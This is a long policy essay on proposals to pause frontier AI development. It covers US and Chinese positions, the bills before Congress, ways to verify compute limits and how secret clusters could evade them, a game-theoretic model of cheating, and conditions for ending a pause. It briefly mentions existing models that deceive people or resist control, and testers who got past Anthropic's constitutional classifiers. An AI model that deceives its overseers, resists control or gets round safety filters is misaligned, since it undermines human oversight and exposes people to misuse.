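Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In a post that WLRN quotes, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This undercuts his own case, because executives who ask for costly rules on their own products have less reason than most to exaggerate the danger, unless they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

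In practice, Trump's administration sometimes stops AI companies. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Otherwise the administration relies on a voluntary agreement that Trump calls "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, thinks there is "too much profit motive" for such promises to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Trump evidently accepts that the government may halt a model, but he objects to a law or treaty that would determine when he does so.

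### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI the day after Trump's speech. Press reports of the meeting don't quote anyone asking for a pause.

Sam Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways to verify what models can do, and an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons. Both men said their companies would slow down when safety required it. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace.

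Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted binding international rules. He urged the council not to believe companies that say they are trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The companies did choose to race, but each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which is why he wanted governments to bind them all.

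The governments disagreed more, Financial Express reported. Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with new global governance, and he offered to share the benefits with allies and partners. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, which was probably a complaint about American restrictions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, asked for common global safety standards and promised to pursue them when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

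The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council could not have ordered a pause even if the other members had wanted one. Shortly before the meeting, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported them, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

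### Lost cures and lost growth

Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill because he thinks families would miss out on medical progress and lower costs. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders accepts that AI can help science and health care but thinks it is too dangerous and gives a handful of companies too much power.

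Castro's argument is strongest against the bill's permanent ban, under which people would never get the cures that only a superintelligence could find. The temporary pause would mostly delay benefits. Doctors and scientists could keep using today's models, and both PauseAI and MIRI would allow specialised medical systems.

Amodei's June essay contains a reason to think a pause would delay medicine less than it seems. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he expects AI to produce candidates faster than regulators can handle them. If regulators already have a long queue, a one-year pause would delay few treatments, and speeding up approvals would help patients more than avoiding the pause. Without a queue, the pause could delay drugs that depend on stronger AI by a full year, and some patients would die waiting for them.

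As a rough estimate, if new models would add one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year pause would leave the American economy about 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is some $300 billion a year, or about six months of ordinary growth. This would be a large loss if the pause achieved nothing, but a country could recover from it. Campaigners compare it with a catastrophe from which nobody would recover. The argument from lost benefits will therefore mostly persuade people who already think that the risk is small or that a pause would not reduce it.

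### Harms that already exist

Some critics think the campaigners worry about the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, answered the 2023 letter with a statement. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from exploited workers, data companies had taken without permission, fake media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and label synthetic media. A pause would do neither, and the systems they complained about would stay in use.

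A good example for these critics is the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, which requires a single incident. It would not cover a chatbot that harmed a thousand people one at a time, or a hiring program that discriminated against them in the same way.

But fear of catastrophe does not seem to make the public care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential danger made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Politicians may respond differently, since Congress can debate only so many bills. Still, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaign about existing products, signed the September letter on catastrophic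 risk. The signatories said that child safety rules for chatbots also deserved Congress's attention.

### Would a pause protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's speed limit. He argued that if rules apply only to companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. People make the same complaint about a pause.

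The argument that compliance costs would keep companies out of the market is weak against most of the bills. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits once a company has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development within 36 months. A company that just meets the spending threshold over those 36 months averages about $333 million a year. If compliance cost it a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 3% of its development budget, which would be a nuisance but would hardly keep it out of the market.

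A pause could protect the leaders much more, because they would keep selling models that nobody else could legally train. Suppose the best existing model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the Sanders and Casar bill limited newcomers to runs below 10²⁵. The newcomers would need methods about 50 times as efficient to match that model. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, that would take about three and a half years (3^3.6 ≈ 50). Until then, customers who wanted the best model would have to buy from the leaders.

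Campaigners can reply that newcomers also struggle without a pause, because the leaders keep improving and each new generation of models tends to cost more to train. A pause would at least stop the leaders from advancing. Congress could also tax their profits or enforce competition law against them. These are fair answers, but the freeze bill's published summaries mention no such help for newcomers.

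Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair, since Amodei asked for protection against favouritism in the June essay, but the worry is reasonable. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026, and in September Trump singled out Amodei in a post about his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a judge could suspend a model, which would protect a company from a vindictive president but might slow an emergency order. Supporters of a pause respond that officials would have less room to play favourites if one threshold stopped every company than if they approved models one by one, though requests for exemptions could bring the problem back.

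## Could a pause be checked and enforced?

A single threshold for every company is of little use unless somebody can tell who has crossed it. The Sanders and Casar bill draws its line at 10²⁵ FLOP. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size needs

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

A developer could finish it with 2,900 chips in 100 days, or with 29,000 chips in 10 days. Lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster but harder to get right, could at most halve the number of chips needed.

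Such a cluster is hard to assemble unnoticed. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so 2,900 of them cost about $116 million, excluding the building. With their servers and cooling they draw about 4.6 megawatts, and only a handful of companies can make chips this advanced. The essay also argues that people would not need a licence for a laptop, because ordinary devices do not contain such chips, and hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100 because of their limited memory and slow connections. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, since nobody can build frontier models without it.

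But the cluster needed gets smaller every year. If the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds annually, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today with about 320 H100s running for 100 days, or with 160 chips that are twice as fast. In a little under five years, 16 H100s would be enough, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many without monitoring.

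### The proposed checks

A chip register would record who buys each AI chip and where it goes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. Governments could start with new chips once they had passed the necessary laws. The chips already sold are a bigger problem. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), but smuggling and rented cloud capacity made the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Even a 10% undercount of a stock that size would miss enough chips for almost a hundred clusters of 2,900.

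Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The owner could log every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample in a data centre that both governments trusted, although Scher and Thiergart expected such a place to be hard to arrange. The log would also have to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, and leaving 8% of them unaccounted for would be enough to allow a forbidden run. At a site with 81,000 chips, 1% would be enough.

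A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, but a group of 128 can answer customers' questions with only a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors could check the connections without reading a company's code, and Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The method would become less useful if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections.

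The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how the research group Epoch AI used satellite pictures in November 2026 to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The analysts counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and estimated the site's capacity at 286 megawatts. Estimates based on the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts) were similar. Using Huawei's sales figures, the analysts inferred that the site held about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. These could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than four days.

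Huawei had announced the site, however, so the analysts knew where to look. A building housing a cluster of 2,900 chips would need less than 2% as much power as Horinger and would look much like any other industrial building. Power readings taken inside a data centre might help distinguish training from serving customers, but Scher and Thiergart doubted this would work against a government determined to deceive inspectors.

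Engineers could also build monitoring into the chips. If a chip has to answer signals from servers in known places, the delay shows roughly how far away it is, so a regulator could notice that someone had moved it. Other designs attach a sealed device that records the chip's activity or restricts which other chips it can connect to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips. Such devices need strong protection against tampering, and protection that stops a company might not stop a government with its own laboratories and plenty of time.

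Whistleblowers can expose a project that instruments have not detected, and governments could start rewarding them now. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes as a model the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian countries, an offer of asylum that includes their families might matter more than money.

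Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose that each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 staff, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. With 20 staff, the chance is 18%. A project that left most of its research to AI systems might need only 20.

### Research that needs few chips

Better methods would steadily weaken a limit on chips, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. Scher, who worked on that draft, cites an analysis of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had devised about half of the innovations using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need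 a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

The June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, though Scher concedes that five are not verification in the usual sense. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, such as interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve are for organisations the authorities already know about. For example, inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could also read a company's code and report only prohibited work, so that foreign officials would not see the rest. The other eight would monitor what declared chips are doing and keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

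One of the paper's best ideas is to review the code of every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the discovery. If inspectors watch all the large clusters, the laboratory cannot use the method there without revealing it to them. The review therefore makes a small secret laboratory less dangerous even if nobody finds it.

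Scher expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency that now takes a little over four years would take more than forty at 10%. A limit on chips would then stay effective for far longer. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and a government that had decided to cheat would be unlikely to prosecute its own scientists.

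The 28 methods vary widely in readiness. Governments could quickly arrange interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed statements from several employees at each company, but most checks on what chips are doing still need substantial research. The AI systems that read the code would have to be hard to fool and trustworthy, but the agreement would exist because people cannot yet guarantee that AI systems are trustworthy.

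Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research. A secret project currently needs chips and experts, who could reveal it, but later it might need only chips. METR's finding that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this change has begun. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression. Obvious candidates include software that monitors researchers' computers and filters that read what people ask an AI model.

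### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even if both sides obey a pause, it may become more fragile over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why with a model of two countries in which the leader's AI is six months ahead. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from adopting the leader's methods, and it has less to adopt as the gap closes.

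Now suppose both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, this doubles the potential speed of research only once a year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year can therefore close the same gap faster than one that starts on the first day, which gives the leader less time to notice and restart its own programme.

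Gan then examines whether monitoring could deter a cheat and whether the two governments would pay for it. The payoffs are invented. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, while a country that secretly races and gets away with it receives 3.2. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would uncover a secret programme, and w the number of months before that programme catches up. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

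3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which is the same as m × w ≥ 0.383.

This corresponds to a 32% chance of detection, which is enough to deter cheating because a country gains only 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. That limits m to at most 0.056, so w has to be at least 6.9 months.

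| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing gives each country a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The switch would come earlier, at month 14.8, if the leader needed a month to restart. If both countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5.

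Gan says that no evidence guides the most important of these values, and the result depends heavily on them. If successful cheating were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the leader would need almost 18 months to respond, and the agreement would fail on the first day. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so cheating would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks. The month numbers are therefore only illustrations, but the underlying problem is real as long as both countries keep adding chips.

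### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario for a pause by the United States and China. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, says the scenario is called Plan A because it is what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. They halt development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. In November the same group forecast superhuman AI researchers for 2027, so an agreement in 2029 might now come too late to control how they are built.

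Each government would declare its chips, inspectors would count them, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The initial equipment for checking them would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, which is little compared with what the companies already spend.

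The missing 1% would be 46,000 H100-equivalents if China has access to 4.6 million, as Washington's Institute for Progress estimates. Together, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a week. The authors reply that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That makes sense while the open projects are advancing, but not from 2035 to 2040, when they would be paused. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the authors remain substantially uncertain.

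Gan thinks Plan A's success depends on cheap monitoring, quick responses and shared safety research, because its pause would last 60 months, three times as long as the agreement survives in the model's main example. Planning a longer pause does not help by itself. In a version of the model with slower technical progress and a six-year pause, the agreement still lasts only about 19 months without those extra terms. The comparison with Plan A is loose because Gan's model freezes AI once it can automate machine learning engineering, well below the level at which Plan A would stop.

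Plan A has another safeguard that Gan's game leaves out. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing it. Each side might hold the off-switches to the other's new data centres, or the new centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. If this worked, new chips would no longer make cheating more attractive. A simpler way to do this would be to stop adding chips during the pause, though companies that want to serve more customers would object.

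Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the openness that Plan A demands because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. But published methods also help a secret laboratory, so Scher wants to keep those methods from spreading. In Gan's model, a follower that learned from the leader only half as fast would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

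*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how both governments would see each other's chips, but not how they would make decisions. If an inspector found an unexplained gap in a log, someone would still have to decide whether it was an accounting error or a secret training run.

### Would China stop?

When Scott Bessent said that "the Chinese won't pause", he assumed that China would use an American pause to overtake the United States. Estimates from the autumn of 2026 suggest that China could do so, but not immediately. The Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Roughly 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, many of them rented through foreign cloud companies. The United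 States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind.

According to the institute, as reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the gap in computing power alone would give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It says Chinese companies close roughly half of that lead by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. If the institute is right, Chinese progress would slow during an American pause because there would be no new American models to learn from.

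China would also struggle to replace foreign chips. The chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships. The main obstacle is a shortage of advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These figures can be put into Gan's model, although its two countries are generic. Research speed in the model scales with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power has about a quarter of its research speed. In Gan's closest case, the follower is six months behind and would catch up in 9.1 months. The United States could therefore pause alone for several months without losing its lead. But a joint pause on the same assumptions would hold for only eight months, less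 than half as long as in the main example, because a more capable rival leaves less time to respond.

The best evidence of China's intentions is what its government has signed, since no poll of them is available. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts of what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026. The two countries would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The main difference between the texts is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. Neither text limits training, chips or research.

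The agreement does not show that China would refuse a pause, because Trump did not want to offer one. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said only that AI must always remain under human control. Afterwards Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to "open it up". That position would rule out most of the inspections a pause needs.

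China has reasons both to resist a joint pause and to accept one. A pause would keep it in second place and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. But China has much less computing power than the United States, so it might fall further behind if the race continued. It might also accept inspections in return for better access to American chips. The United States could find out whether China would agree only by making an offer, and it would lose little from a refusal if its own pause depended on China's.

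The talks may at least give officials some practice. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also relies on each government to report its own companies' accidents, whereas a pause would require each to let the other check compliance for itself.

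### Punishing a company and punishing a country

A company's own government is in the best position to punish it. It can fine the company, withdraw its licence or imprison its managers, and the Sanders and Casar bill would dissolve it. Officials could also order chip makers and cloud providers to stop supplying it, which would end a large training run without a trial. Other governments have weaker tools. They can ban a foreign company's products, freeze any assets within their reach and refuse to sell it chips.

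Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check the results. If American inspectors caught a Chinese company training a forbidden model, the Chinese government would have to stop it. If the government did nothing, the United States would be in a dispute with China rather than with the company. Scher and colleagues also leave it to each government to prevent forbidden work in its own country.

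A pause would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, because each can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Enforcement would be easier against smaller countries, which depend on others for advanced chips. If the United States, Taiwan and a few other suppliers refused to sell to a country that broke the rules, that country would struggle to build large computing clusters.

The same penalty would hurt China, but the United States already imposes much of it by restricting sales of advanced chips, even though no pause exists. It tightened those restrictions in November 2026, a few days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A sanction can encourage compliance only if a country can avoid it by complying, so the United States would first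 have to relax its present controls and then threaten to restore them.

China could retaliate against an American violation too. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, and it could also restrict rare earths. Each country could therefore impose painful sanctions on the other, though it would also hurt itself by doing so. Most other countries could do little if the United States broke the agreement.

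The victim of cheating could also start training again, which is the punishment in Gan's model and needs nobody's permission. But the threat is believable only if the victim would rather race than wait. In the scenario behind the model, a race started at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would do better to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat believable. The people who most fear superintelligence therefore have the least reason to rely on this punishment early in a pause.

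Plan A's off-switches would let a government punish a rival without restarting the race or bombing the rival's data centres, a step MIRI's draft treaty would allow. But each government would have to give the other the power to switch off its newest data centres, and trust it not to use that power in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

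## What would end a pause, and what rules would follow?

When Stop the AI Race announced its March 2026 march in San Francisco, an SFist reporter wrote that the organisers were not explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish. They were clear about how a pause should begin but made no demand about how it should end. Researchers have neglected the question too. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that they have naturally worked on the restrictions first, although any government that signed an agreement would want to know how it could leave.

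The table gives the exit condition in each proposal, meaning whatever has to happen before the pause ends.

| Proposal | Exit condition | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | At least six months pass | Nobody named | Shared safety protocols, which outside experts audit |
| Stop the AI Race | None stated; in practice, a major rival starts training again | Each company | Not stated |
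| PauseAI | Developers can guarantee safety, and the technology is under democratic control | An international agency | The agency approves large training runs and deployments |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a global AI project | The United States and China | The global project continues under monitoring |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Implied: the risk is acceptable again | National AI safety institutes | Regular testing of large models |
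| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department has its staff and its rules | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Charters and approvals; superintelligence stays illegal |
| Data centre moratorium | Congress passes the required laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress | Federal approval of AI products, shared gains, local vetoes over data centres |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named | Not stated |
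| Pull the Plug | None stated | Presumably citizens' assemblies | Whatever the assemblies decide |
| Stop AI | None | Nobody | A permanent ban |
| Finke | Five years pass and the signatories agree on conditions for raising the limit | The signatories, advised by a new organisation | Gradual increases in the limit |

Some of these proposals would end the pause on a set date. Others would end it once an institution is ready, and the rest would first require a scientific finding or public agreement.

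### Dates, regulators and proof

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check, but the danger may remain when that date arrives. A six-month pause that began in March 2023 could have ended that September, two months before Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Companies could then have resumed training before either government had an official body to test their models.

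Arms control has produced similar disappointments. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed only one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026, when both countries still had thousands of warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty ended in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice, and the naval powers went back to building battleships. With a known end date, developers who expect no renewal could also spend the last part of a pause preparing for a burst of training, as Finke points out.

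Under the Ban Act, the new department could have all its staff and rules in place long before any company knew how to control the systems it was applying to build. Officials could then refuse every application, which would in effect continue the pause, or approve some and hope the systems proved controllable. The permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out the worst case only if officials could recognise a superintelligence before anyone finished training it.

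The pause might also loosen before it formally ends. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the head of the department would adjust the 10²⁵-operation threshold every year. Lowering it would make sense as training methods improve. But a department head who disliked the pause might raise it to 10²⁷, and companies could then train much larger models while the department was still hiring.

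Waiting for knowledge avoids an early restart, at the risk of waiting forever. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody can ever make superintelligence safe. Suppose also that if it is possible, researchers have a 10% chance of finding out how in any given year. The chance that the pause is still in force after t years is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ,

which is 48% after ten years and 30% after twenty. The numbers are invented, but anyone who wants proof of safety should expect some chance of a very long pause, and the Washington Naval Treaty lasted less than 15 years. PauseAI accepts this. Its 2024 proposal warned that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case developers should never train such systems. If that turns out to be true, PauseAI and Stop AI want the same thing.

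It also matters who decides that the problem is solved. Companies that have promised to pause under certain conditions usually decide this themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta 50% for its commitment to stop until it has sufficient controls. During such a pause, Meta would add temporary safeguards, study the threat, revise its own policy and keep investigating whether any barriers to a catastrophe remained. Being able to revise its policy during a pause also lets a company change the standard it must meet.

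Public consent is easier to determine than scientific truth, but it is less stable. A majority that approved of superintelligence might change its mind after an accident, and both companies and campaigners would spend heavily to influence it. The data centre bill deals with this by making consent a formal act, the passage of a law by Congress, which anyone can verify. The findings at the start of the bill, which the U.S. Senate published in March, quote both the six months of the 2023 letter and the scientific consensus of the 2025 statement, but the moratorium itself uses neither.

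### An agreement that leaves its exit for later

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the computation used in training. He assumes that a few countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The signatories could end such a pause gradually by raising the limit in steps, since a high enough limit would amount to no agreement.

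He judges each possible exit by four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the condition reflects whether the danger has really gone down, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it;
- sovereignty, or how much freedom a government keeps to leave if it changes its mind;
- verifiability, or how easily everyone can tell whether the condition holds;
- precedent, or how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

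He ranks them roughly in that order of importance, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A less frightened government would care more about sovereignty.

No way of ending a pause does well on every criterion. A fixed date scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty but has few other strengths. A period without AI accidents is easy to verify, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident on purpose, and a good safety record with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones. A single global AI project would end the race between companies, but it could become more powerful than some of the countries that created it. Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on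 accuracy, but it has little precedent and governments would find it harder to verify.

Governments could sign a pause agreement for different reasons. One might fear AI that escapes human control, while another worries about engineered pandemics or unemployment. Finke says that any acceptable conditions for ending the pause must cover all three risks (rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change). He sketches a possible test for each but doesn't recommend any of them.

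To end a pause prompted by fears of rogue AI, developers might have to produce a capable model whose outputs they could explain completely from concepts identified inside it. No one has done this for a frontier model. If the concern were social change, each government might have to submit a report on how it would cope with rapid job losses and international upheaval. The report would be a much easier condition to meet, because a government can write a plan without being able to carry it out.

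For misuse, a developer might have to show that skilled testers could not get a model to produce harmful output. Finke describes tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. Anthropic then opened a version to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result as its exit condition, governments would have lifted the limit because of a safeguard that later failed.

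Since nobody can yet write a reliable condition, Finke would let the signatories postpone the decision. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising the limit. If the signatories accepted the conditions, they would apply from then on. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to do research and left restrictions for later. They agreed on binding limits two years afterwards in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, imposing restrictions from the first day and leaving the exit for later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

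But this would let a reluctant government easily get out of the agreement by rejecting every proposal for five years, refusing an extension and waiting for it to lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. That would weaken a lone holdout, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to be left out of the group.

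A country could also withdraw at four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to compete. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, because past treaty withdrawals have caused trouble. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations does not recognise its departure.

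AI development would not stop completely during the five years either, as Finke acknowledges. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one 3⁵ = 243 times as large at the start. The signatories would have to lower the limit or restrict research to keep models from improving during the pause, as MIRI's treaty would.

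### What people would do during a pause

In her essay *Pause World*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US imagines life after a treaty. She thinks academics could catch up with the companies. Peer review takes so long that published studies generally describe models at least a year old. If the companies stopped training ever larger models, independent researchers could study the existing ones properly, and a consensus could form among scientists who don't all depend on the industry.

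Most of Elmore's essay consists of open questions. Elmore asks whether alignment is possible or people must keep AI below a certain limit forever, and what principle they would use to set that limit. Other questions are whether AI systems might be sentient and, if so, whether it would be wrong to use them, and what should happen to people who can no longer earn a living from their labour. Elmore also asks how much inequality society can tolerate, whether leaders can consult AI without losing their own judgement, and how countries without an AI industry would share in the benefits.

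She does not say which of these questions people must answer before training resumes. The one about alignment clearly belongs in an exit condition, and the one about sentience might. But people have argued about inequality for centuries, and a pause that lasted until they settled it would never end. Advocates of a temporary pause have to separate the problems that should be solved during the pause from those people could keep discussing after training resumes.

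During a pause, researchers would study why existing models deceive people or resist control, test possible remedies and look for ways to tell whether they work. Engineers would build equipment to check that everyone was complying. Finke proposes a cheap first step that needs no treaty, a survey of American and Chinese experts on which dangers matter and which methods are most promising. He expects contradictory answers at first and no clear majority, so a pause that required expert consensus to end could not end today.

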